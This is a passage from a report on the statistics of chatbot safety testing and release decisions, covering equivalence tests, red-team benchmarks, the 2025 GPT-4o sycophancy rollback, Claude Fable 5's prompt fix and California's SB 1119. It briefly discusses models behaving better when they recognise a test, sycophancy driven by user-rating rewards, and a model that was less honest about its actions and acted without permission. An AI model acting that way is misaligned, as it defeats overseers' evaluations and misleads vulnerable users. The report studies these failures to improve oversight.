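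Pooling smaller trials can reveal an effect that most of them miss individually. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five had found a statistically significant effect. Together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors had been slow to recognise this because most of the individual results looked negative. Six chatbot trials with 500 users each could be combined to cover 3,000 users, provided that they all counted the same events and reported the counts even when they were zero.

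### Showing that an effect is small

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume the product has no effect and check whether the data contradict that assumption. In an equivalence test, they instead assume the effect is large enough to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the most common version. Researchers first choose a margin, such as 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether the data would be surprising if the product made people worse by 0.1, and again if it made them better by 0.1. If the data would be surprising in both cases at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true effect lies between the two limits. In practice, they check that the entire 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin.

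A safety trial can usually drop the upper limit and test only whether the product is worse by more than the margin, because making people happier is no reason to hold back a chatbot. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it suits a company updating an existing product.

For a full equivalence test, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and z₂ is 1.28 for 80% power. With a margin of 0.1, n = 2 × 8.56 / 0.01, or about 1,700 people per group. A non-inferiority test needs about 1,240. Both figures assume that the product truly has no effect. If it makes people worse by 0.05, half the margin, the non-inferiority test needs nearly 5,000 people per group to have the same chance of passing.

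An equivalence test in effect puts the burden of proof on the maker, because a small study no longer works in its favor. A company that only has to report "no significant harm" benefits from a study of 30 people, since a study that small will rarely find anything. If the company must instead show that harm is below a margin, the same study will almost certainly fail because its confidence interval will be too wide.

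A trial can find no harm and still miss a serious one if its margin, the largest effect it treats as negligible, is too wide. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin could use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This may be acceptable in academic psychology, but here a company's research budget would determine its safety limit. If 16% of users normally score in the range for depression and scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.41 standard deviations in the average score would raise that share to 28%. The margin should be the smallest effect of concern, and the company should publish it before the trial.

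Careless research also makes an equivalence test easier to pass. When some of the control group secretly use the product, the measured effect shrinks, and with a large enough trial researchers may conclude that a true fall of 0.13 is smaller than 0.1. Anyone judging an equivalence trial should therefore check how many participants followed their instructions.

The table applies a margin of 0.1 to some possible results. Negative numbers mean worse emotional health. The first two results come from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

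| Comparison | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer against colder model | −0.05 to 0.05 | Any difference is smaller than the margin |
| Emotional against political topics | −0.11 to −0.01 | There is a harm, and it may exceed the margin |
| Hypothetical large trial | −0.07 to −0.01 | There is a harm, but it is smaller than the margin |
| Hypothetical trial with 77 people per group | −0.32 to 0.32 | The trial can't tell |

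The warmer model passes comfortably. The result for emotional topics is closer than it looks, because its 90% interval ends at about −0.10, almost exactly at the limit.

That trial compared two AI models with each other. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI with going without it. The researchers asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the reported p-value implies an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. General wellbeing didn't change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have felt less lonely because they expected to. Even so, a trial that compares only two versions of a chatbot can't rule out an effect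 like this one.

### What an average can hide

Severe harm to a small minority can fit inside a narrow interval around zero, as the earlier example of one user in 50 showed. Benefits to other users can also cancel out the harm in the average. If 10% of users improve by half a standard deviation, 5% get worse by a full standard deviation, and the rest don't change, the average effect is zero, and a larger trial would only estimate that average more precisely.

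In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, average emotional health was the same with both kinds of model, but 23% of all participants showed the signs of dependency described earlier, and the warmer models made these signs more common.

A better approach is to count the people who get much worse and set a separate limit on their number. This takes a larger trial. Suppose 5% of people normally get much worse during a month and a chatbot raises this to 7%. A trial with 800 people per group would detect the difference only about 39% of the time, and one would need about 2,200 per group to detect it 80% of the time.

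Testers can also check for harm in groups that seem likely to be at risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to name these subgroups in advance and calculate the power to detect differences between them. This power is usually low. If two subgroups each make up half of a trial's participants, the estimated difference between their effects is twice as uncertain as the estimated overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

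It is also easy to choose the wrong subgroups. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but found no such pattern for people who used it for more time each day. A tester who had compared only heavy and light users would have seen nothing. (With two comparisons, the first result could also be luck.)

The 3/n rule also applies to a subgroup in which no one comes to harm, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If a trial of 1,000 people includes 40 who have had a psychotic episode before, and no one has one during the trial, the upper limit on the risk for people like those 40 is 3/40, or 7.5%. The limit for the whole trial, 0.3%, is a poor guide to their risk.

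### What red-team evaluations can prove

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model misbehave, often with a fixed set of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how well eight widely used sets can detect a difference between two models. If an older model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%, the chance of detecting that improvement ranges from 14.9% with the smallest set (250 prompts) to 59.3% with the largest (2,100). For an 80% chance, each model would have to answer about 3,679 prompts, or 4,670 if the tester also wants to detect a change for the worse.

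These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the failure rates Kaur assumed. They don't rank the sets by quality, and the sets measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur points out that comparing two models is much harder than putting a limit on one model's failure rate. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that an update has cut a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. But if a model answers all 520 without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%.

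Small sets are also adequate when failures are common. If the older model fails on 8% of prompts, half of the eight sets have enough statistical power to detect a drop to 4%. Failures were about that common on OpenAI's 2025 mental health set, where the updated GPT-5 still failed 7.4% of the time. But small sets can easily miss rare, severe failures. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts would get through AdvBench without a failure 95% of the time.

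All these calculations treat prompts as independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. SIM-VAIL ran each user profile three times with each chatbot, and the scores for repeated runs correlated at about 0.75. Using that figure, the correction is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, so a chatbot's 90 conversations carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. If all 90 were clean, the limit would be roughly 8%, not 3.3%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that a proper limit requires a statistical model of the clusters.

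Outsiders can rarely make even the approximate calculation. In a preliminary review of nine published reports on advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### When a clean result should reassure

Absence of evidence does count when the test would probably have found the harm. Imagine 1,000 new products, of which 200 are harmful, so the probability that any one of them is harmful starts at 0.20. A test raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless products, which means that 760 of the 800 pass. What a pass is worth depends on how many harmful products also get through:

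- If the test catches half of them, 100 pass, and the probability that a product with a clean result is harmful is 100/860, or 0.12.
- If the test catches 90%, only 20 pass, and the probability is 20/780, or 0.03.

The release threshold calculated earlier, for a harm nine times as large as the benefit, was a 0.1 probability of harm. By that threshold, the first product should stay off the market and the second can go on sale, although their test reports might be identical. The test has to catch at least 58% of harmful products to bring the probability below 0.1.

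Few testers know what share of faulty products their test catches. Kaur recommends running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the fault, to see how often the test detects it. A developer could build 20 versions of a companion chatbot with different faults, such as one that flatters users in a manic state and one that discourages them from seeing friends. If the test catches 18 of them, its detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Even at 68%, a clean result would reduce the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.08. However, deliberately built faults are likely to be more obvious than ones nobody has thought of, so the test may catch a smaller share of those.

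The test must also let harmless products pass. If a test is so aggressive that 90% of harmful and harmless products alike fail it, its results provide no information about which products are harmful. Kaur therefore argues that the share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure of a red-team evaluation.

The rarity of the failure affects the result just as much. Suppose again that the starting probability that the model is harmful is 0.20, and that a harmful model fails twice as often as an acceptable one. If the harmful model fails on 1% of prompts, 520 clean answers reduce the probability to about 0.02. If it fails on 0.1%, they reduce it only to 0.16. In the 1% case, even a single failure in 520 prompts would be evidence that the model is acceptable, because a harmful model would fail about five times on average. Kaur calculates that a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as evidence.

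A second clean result adds less than people tend to assume. If two independent tests each catch half of harmful products, passing both would lower the probability that a product is harmful from 0.20 to about 0.06. But if both tests use similar simulated users and the same judge, they may miss the same products, and the probability could still be 0.12 after the second pass.

The starting probability is partly a matter of judgement. A starting probability of 0.50 falls to 0.34 after a clean result from the weaker test and to about 0.10 after one from the stronger. Starting with no opinion also requires a choice, because statisticians represent "no opinion" in several ways that give different results. After 810 clean conversations, one common choice gives an expected failure rate of 0.12% and another gives 0.06%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that researchers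 should openly use what they already know, and that using a cautious upper limit as if it were the best estimate can backfire in later decisions. For a companion chatbot, that knowledge includes how similar products have behaved, which is a reason to start with a higher probability for a persona that pleads with users to stay than for a homework planner.

### Testing many outcomes

A trial that measures ten outcomes will often find a statistically significant harm by chance, so researchers usually apply a stricter standard to each one. This also makes real harm easier to miss. A trial with 390 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in one outcome. If the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by ten, the chance drops to 49%, so a product can look safer because they measured more outcomes.

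Experts disagree about how to balance false alarms against missed harms. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false findings could mislead a young field. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which is about whether AI helps people do dangerous things, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want lenient corrections, with the uncorrected results published too, and at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. Detecting a fall of 0.1 with that probability takes about 2,600 people per group. Their approach is better suited to a search for harm, while the stricter threshold makes sense for a company claiming that its product improves people's lives.

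Equivalence tests avoid part of this problem. If a company must show that all ten outcomes are within their margins, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a product that is harmful on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a harmless product may fail. With 80% power for each outcome and no correlation between them, it would pass all ten only 11% of the time. The company therefore has to recruit more people or test only a few outcomes that matter, which it must choose before the trial so that it can't drop the ones that turn out badly.

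Zhao and colleagues handled this sensibly. They had named loneliness in advance as a separate question and tested it without a correction, but they corrected the results for groups of related outcomes. The correction raised the p-value for satisfaction with social interactions, for example, from 0.053 to 0.066. They reported both figures, so readers can judge the result with or without the correction.

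### Unrepresentative samples and models that recognise tests

A limit applies only to the kinds of people and conversations the researchers sampled. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People too attached to a chatbot to consider doing so would have stayed away, and they may be the users for whom giving it up would matter most.

Test prompts can be just as unrepresentative. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows only that the sets don't represent ordinary use, which their designers never meant them to do. But a tester who finds zero failures on such a set can't put any limit on failures in ordinary use without a reason to expect the model to behave similarly in both.

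*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template in which a claim names the population, the product, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the period. Kirk and colleagues' result would become: "In UK adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks, a warmer model changed average emotional health by between −0.05 and 0.05 standard deviations, compared with a colder one." Written this way, it is easier to see that the result doesn't show companion apps are safe for teenagers.

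Finally, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in SIM-VAIL in which the chatbot recognised that it was part of an automated audit. This is only modestly reassuring, because a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. If half of harmful models recognised a test and behaved well, a test that normally catches 90% would catch only 45%, and a clean result would leave the probability of harm at 0.13 instead of 0.03. Running more conversations wouldn't help, because those models would behave well in all of them. A positive control wouldn't reveal the problem either if the deliberately faulty model can't recognise tests.

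Replaying real users' conversations, as OpenAI does, should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. After release, the company can compare the model's behaviour in tests and with users. If it behaves noticeably worse with users, its clean results before release deserve much less weight, and so do those of any later model that took the same tests.

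## Deciding on release when the evidence conflicts

A company that runs several kinds of test on an update will often get conflicting results. Scores may improve while the experts who talk to the model become uneasy, or the finished product may pass a test that the underlying model fails. OpenAI had to weigh such results when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, as did Anthropic before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and both companies went ahead. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, while Anthropic kept its model on the market and relied on written instructions to correct it.

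### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

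OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch, including an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one.

| Evidence | Result | What it could show about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Little, because no test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Good enough to proceed | Little, because they mostly covered malicious users |
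| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Little, because users tend to like flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off | A warning, though a vague one |

Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from this version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

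OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. VentureBeat cited one example in which it had praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

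### The evidence that counted for too much

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later described this as the wrong call. The test was weak evidence, for two reasons. First, OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by them, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. Second, in the experiments on sycophantic advice described earlier, people preferred the chatbot that flattered them, so a sycophantic update should do at least as well in an A/B test as a sound one.

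A hypothetical calculation shows how much each result should have counted. Suppose that 20% of updates are too sycophantic, and that 80% of those win their A/B test, compared with 60% of sound updates. After a win, the probability that the update is too sycophantic is

0.20 × 0.80 / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.25

so the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. Now suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones. Their unease raises the probability to

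0.25 × 0.50 / (0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 0.63

That probability is too high for release even if the harm would be no larger than the benefit, in which case the threshold is 0.5. But if the testers feel uneasy about 30% of sound updates, the probability is only 0.36. A company therefore needs to record how often its testers' doubts turn out to be right.

OpenAI promised several changes. It would treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It would also announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, having concluded that no launch is "small". (The law has a related idea, substantial modification,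 for updates that call for a new assessment.)

Most of these changes address the actual mistake. OpenAI's plan to give long-term user satisfaction more weight than immediate feedback is less convincing, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

### Claude Fable 5 and its system prompt

Anthropic's new model did well in one setting and badly in another. In the company's multi-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, another Claude model plays the user, and a conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic runs the test on the model alone, as other businesses receive it through the API (the connection they use to build their own products), and on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt. The last row of figures below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for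 Fable 5.1, and the rest come from its card for Fable 5.

| Appropriate conversations | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | Not available |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Without the prompt, Fable 5 scored 12 points lower than Mythos Preview. If the margins are 95% intervals, the margin for the difference is √(14² + 13²) ≈ 19 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 31 points to a gain of 7. Anthropic reported a regression. This was sensible because its experts had also found the replies slightly weaker overall. Fable 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute this practice, and research has not shown that it reduces the urge.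 The model was also more likely to label a user's distress as depression when the user had not mentioned a diagnosis, but it was better at acknowledging hopelessness without agreeing that nothing would change.

Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt before launch to address these faults. With the new prompt, the model suggested substitutes less often, made fewer unrequested diagnoses, and partly stopped validating users who avoided professional help. The prompt had less effect on the model's validation of self-harm as an effective way to cope, a fault its predecessor shared. A score of 96% can hide such a fault because each conversation is graded as a whole against a rubric. The score is also imprecise, since the published margins suggest it is based on fewer than 50 conversations, of which about two probably failed.

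Developers have good reason to fix the product instead of the model. They can change a prompt in hours, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, whereas retraining takes longer and may cause new faults elsewhere. The fix had little downside in this case, since Fable 5 refused 0.45% of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai and none without the prompt. People who used claude.ai also got a better product than before, as Fable 5 scored 11 points higher there than Opus 4.8, more than the combined margin of about 9.

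However, the prompt applies only on claude.ai. A companion app built on Fable 5 would have its own prompt, perhaps one describing a devoted girlfriend, and its users could get the model that handled 58% of these conversations appropriately. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards and publishes its prompt, so they can copy the wording, but it doesn't require them to. A model can also stop following written instructions during a conversation, as happened in Kirk and colleagues' tests. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that fully addressing it would require larger changes to how companies develop and train their models.

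Whether the release made things better overall depends on where people have these conversations. Let s be the share that take place in products with no safeguards of their own. Compared with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 gained 11 points on claude.ai and lost 3 without the prompt, so the average improves if

11 × (1 − s) > 3 × s

or s < 0.79. Compared with Sonnet 4.6, which was better without the prompt, s has to be below 0.47. These limits are very uncertain because the scores are, and Anthropic doesn't publish s with them. An average is also little comfort to the users of an unprotected companion app. Anthropic could protect them by requiring any developer of such an app to pass the same test with the finished product.

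In June, Anthropic wrote that it was working on the problem in training for future models. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and its score without the prompt was 60%, practically unchanged. Its replies had improved in some ways. It suggested substitutes for self-harm less often than its predecessor and more often asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. But it still sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way to cope, or reinforced users' fears about seeking help, though always in replies that discouraged self-harm. A revised prompt again fixed this only partly. A temporary fix like this can easily become permanent if nobody sets a date for replacing it. Anthropic has since released another version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

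### A procedure for the decision

Both cases suggest rules that a company can adopt before it sees any results.

The company should list the harms it is concerned about and name a test for each, with a pass mark and the setting in which that mark applies. It should not release the product until every harm on the list has a test. This rule alone would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release tests covered neither. The list should also state that user ratings and return visits can't make up for a failed safety test.

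**Regressions.** An update should be no worse than the current version by more than a small margin on any serious harm. To show this, the company needs more conversations than Anthropic appears to have used. If both versions handle 60% of conversations appropriately and the margin is 5 points, an 80% chance of passing requires about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,190

independent conversations with each version. At VERA-MH's cost of about $1.10 per conversation, that is roughly $1,300 per version, which a large developer can easily afford.

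Small regressions can also add up. If five updates in a row were each 4 points worse than the version before, all would be within the margin, but the fifth would be 20 points worse than the original. The company should compare each update with a fixed earlier version as well as with the current one. If it accepts a regression because a fix such as a system prompt is meant to correct it, the company should test the fix on conversations it didn't use to write the fix, and set an end date for the exception.

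The person who can stop a release should not be judged by how many people use the product. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder, and HH did well on them. OpenAI's post-mortem makes the model's behaviour a reason to block a launch but doesn't name anyone who can do it. Companies could reasonably let any senior tester pause a release for a week and require a named executive to sign any decision to overrule the tester.

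A short pause loses fairly little of an update's benefit. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so a week's delay would lose about a tenth of an update's benefit. If the possible harm is as large as the benefit, the pause is worthwhile when it has more than about a 10% chance of preventing a harmful release. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

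OpenAI has since shown that it will cancel a launch over a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks, but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. A rule against regressions should work the same way, blocking a model that behaves worse than its predecessors even if it is more capable. But the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model for making users more dependent, since neither fault concerned dependence.

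An expert tester's feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against a percentage, so the company should turn it into something testable. Testers should talk to the old and new versions without knowing which is which, answer a question about each harm on the list, and write down their opinions before seeing the A/B results. If several are uneasy, they can collect examples for colleagues to turn into a quick test. In April 2025, sending both versions a few hundred messages from users with bad plans or strange beliefs would probably have revealed the problem in an afternoon. If the quick test finds nothing, the doubt should count for less, but the tester should still be able to ask for a slower rollout.

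Before launch, the company should write down the results, the objections, who decided, and what later finding would change the decision. This record would show whether OpenAI's testers had warned of sycophancy or only of an odd tone. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 is a good public example because it discloses the regression, the fix and the remaining faults. However, its results for suicide and self-harm, like OpenAI's scores, have no pass mark.

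### Releasing in stages

Some faults will appear only in real use, so a company should release a product to a few people first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff and public release. For a consumer chatbot, public release could begin with adult volunteers and then expand to 1%, 5% and 25% of users, with a minimum time at each stage.

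OpenAI's April 2025 update reached everyone about a day after the rollout began, and the company then spent two days monitoring early use. If it had done that monitoring with 1% of users, at most about 5 million people would have had the sycophantic version, instead of up to 500 million. But a small rollout helps only if the company measures the right thing. The A/B test was also a small rollout, and its results supported launching the update.

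A stopping rule sets in advance which result will halt the rollout. Suppose long experience shows that reviewers find an average of 20 replies endorsing a delusion in every 100,000 they sample. If a new version produces 35 in a day's sample of 100,000, chance alone would explain a count that high on fewer than one day in 500, so the company could set 35 as the count that automatically stops the rollout. For the worst failures, such as encouraging suicide, a single confirmed case should pause the rollout while people investigate.

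A company can look for harms that develop over months by keeping a random 2% of users on the old version for half a year and inviting people from both groups to answer questions about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. Once everyone has the new version, the company has no comparison group.

The company should also respond to evidence from outsiders. In October 2026 Common Sense Media found failures in five areas and called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI's own tests for users under 18 had shown an improvement a month earlier, but a model can improve and still be unsafe for teenagers. To check whether it is, the company can try to reproduce each reported failure, then add those it confirms to its own tests.

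Rollback is the last safeguard, but it can't undo harm already done, and it works only if the old version is still ready to run. Companies should practise it, since even OpenAI needed about a day to roll back.

### Consent

Staged release gives a company evidence from real users, with their own histories and troubles, that no earlier test can provide. It also means testing a possibly harmful product on people who may not know they are part of a trial. Companies can reply that every launch is a kind of experiment, and that launching to everyone at once is a worse one because it exposes more people and leaves no comparison group.

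The reply is right about the total harm. In the earlier three-year example (B = 100, H = 900), with a 20% chance of harm, a three-month study had an expected value of about 73 before release and 65 when run on all users. Running it on 5% of users gives

0.8 × 100 × (33/36 + 0.05 × 3/36) − 0.2 × 900 × 0.05 × 3/36 ≈ 73

The small rollout removes nearly all of the expected loss. But each person in the 5% faces the same risk as in a full launch, and keeping the group small does not make it fairer to expose them without asking.

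Who should try a new product can sensibly depend on whether the company has an unresolved reason to expect harm. If two versions have passed every test and no expert objects to either, comparing them on ordinary users seems acceptable, provided that the company tells users it runs such comparisons and lets them opt out. If testers have raised a doubt that nobody has answered, only informed adult volunteers should try the product. By that standard, the GPT-4o launch was wrong even as an experiment, because OpenAI knew that some of its experts were uneasy and its users didn't. Companies should also get users' explicit agreement before surveying them about loneliness or dependence. OpenAI's researchers argued for the same requirement in experiments on emotional wellbeing.

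Volunteers are probably keener on new technology than other users and less likely to be in crisis. A good result from volunteers therefore justifies a small, closely watched rollout, but it doesn't show that the product is safe for people who didn't volunteer.

### Withdrawing a model that people love

The longer a company waits to withdraw a harmful model, the more people may have grown attached to it. OpenAI removed its April update after a few days, but GPT-4o itself was harder to replace. Users missed GPT-4o's friendly tone after the move to GPT-5, and in October 2025 OpenAI brought back a warmer style and customisable personalities, according to The Decoder. The same article describes heavy commercial pressure, so concern for users was probably not the only motive.

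When a company withdraws an AI product, users' complaints are hard to interpret. They may come from people who have lost something that helped them, or from people who had become dependent, and many users could be both. Soulmate's users grieved when the app shut down, and their grief was real whether the app had helped them or made them dependent. If a company treats every complaint as proof that a product is good, it will have the most trouble removing its most addictive models.

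The speed of withdrawal should depend on the harm. If a model encourages suicide, the company should switch it off at once and offer support to the people who miss it. If the harm is a slow increase in dependence, the company can give several weeks' notice, let users keep their conversations, and reduce the model's warmth gradually. It should also make sure the persona doesn't plead with anyone to stay. When a company expects users to become attached to a feature, it needs stronger evidence before launch, because removing the feature later would distress some of them.

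## What the law requires before release

A release procedure like this one is voluntary, because few laws require any evidence of a chatbot's effects on its users before it goes on sale. From 1 July 2027, California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) will require the maker of a companion chatbot open to children to document a risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, after the Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

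Adam's Law most closely matches "test and disclose", one of the four ways to allocate the burden of proof, though the maker does not have to disclose most of what it finds.

### Who is covered, and for which harms

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the duty falls on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. If a small company builds a companion app on Claude, that company has to assess the app, and Anthropic probably doesn't. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the product can do, not by how its maker advertises it. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026, a law firm's analysis).

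An operator that keeps children out doesn't need an assessment. It only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Nobody has to assess the risk to adults, although the median age of users in the Human Line Project's 185 accounts of harm was 35.

The assessment covers four kinds of harm to under-18s:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
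- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The law doesn't cover cognitive harm. A homework assistant could lower pupils' unaided exam scores as much as the ordinary chatbot did in the Turkish trial, and its maker wouldn't have to mention it. The maker of a chatbot that left a million teenagers slightly lonelier might not have to mention that either, because the law covers psychological harm only when it is severe.

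### What goes into the assessment

The operator must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm and describe the evaluation's methods at a high level. The description must cite the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted, and describe any other tests and any child safety experts who helped develop new ones. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate every risk to children that the assessment identified.

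The benchmark rule is sensible, since no public test covers every feature. But the law doesn't define what counts as a good justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that it is small.

The words "any evaluation" are also weaker than they look, because a company that never tested for emotional harm could argue that it has no results to summarise. A prosecutor could reply that an assessment without that testing isn't "comprehensive", as the law requires it to be, and courts will have to decide. The duty to mitigate has a similar weakness. It applies only to risks that the assessment identified, so a company that looks harder for harm may have to mitigate more risks.

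The law also does not require an outcome measure, so an operator can rely entirely on behaviour measures. The only test with people that the law requires is of the settings. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must check that representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

### What the final version leaves out

The enacted text sets no numerical pass mark, such as a failure rate, a score or a smallest effect of concern, and it doesn't require operators to choose their own. An operator can release its chatbot as soon as it finishes the assessment, without sending the document to anyone or getting a regulator's approval.

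Earlier drafts required more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June draft required operators to assess how likely each harm was, how the risks differed by age group, what was known about children's vulnerabilities, and what data from actual use showed. The final version replaced this list with the summary of results and methods, so an operator can report that its chatbot passed a benchmark without estimating how many children it might harm.

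A later draft would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to a minor. The drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators struck out this requirement, and nothing in the enacted text replaces it. Under the draft, a company whose product was still dangerous would have broken the law even if it had done its paperwork. A prosecutor now has to find fault with the assessment, the mitigation or one of the specific safeguards.

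Legislators also removed a deadline of 1 July 2027 for assessing chatbots already on the market. A product on sale by then needs no assessment until its maker substantially modifies it. Most chatbots may soon lose this exemption because developers update them so often, but a companion app that nobody maintains could keep it for years.

### A file for an update that adds memory

If a companion app with users aged 13 to 17 adds memory, this materially changes what the product does, so it is a substantial modification and needs an assessment. The table shows what a thin assessment file might contain and what would make it useful.

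| The law asks for | A thin file | A useful file |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each covered harm | One suicide-risk score and a paragraph on each other harm | Results for each harm with memory on and off |
| Methods and research | The benchmark's name and two papers | Also the number of conversations, the judge's error rates and a pass mark set in advance |
| Other tests, or a reason for having none | "No public benchmark covers memory, and we lack the staff to build one" | Simulated teenagers who return for ten conversations each |
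| Experts consulted on new methods | None, because there were no new methods | Clinicians who checked a sample of the scores |
| Mitigation | Memory off by default | Also limits on what memory can recall, tested on new conversations |

A file with little evidence might satisfy the law, but if its only score came from a test such as VERA-MH, it would contain no information about memory.

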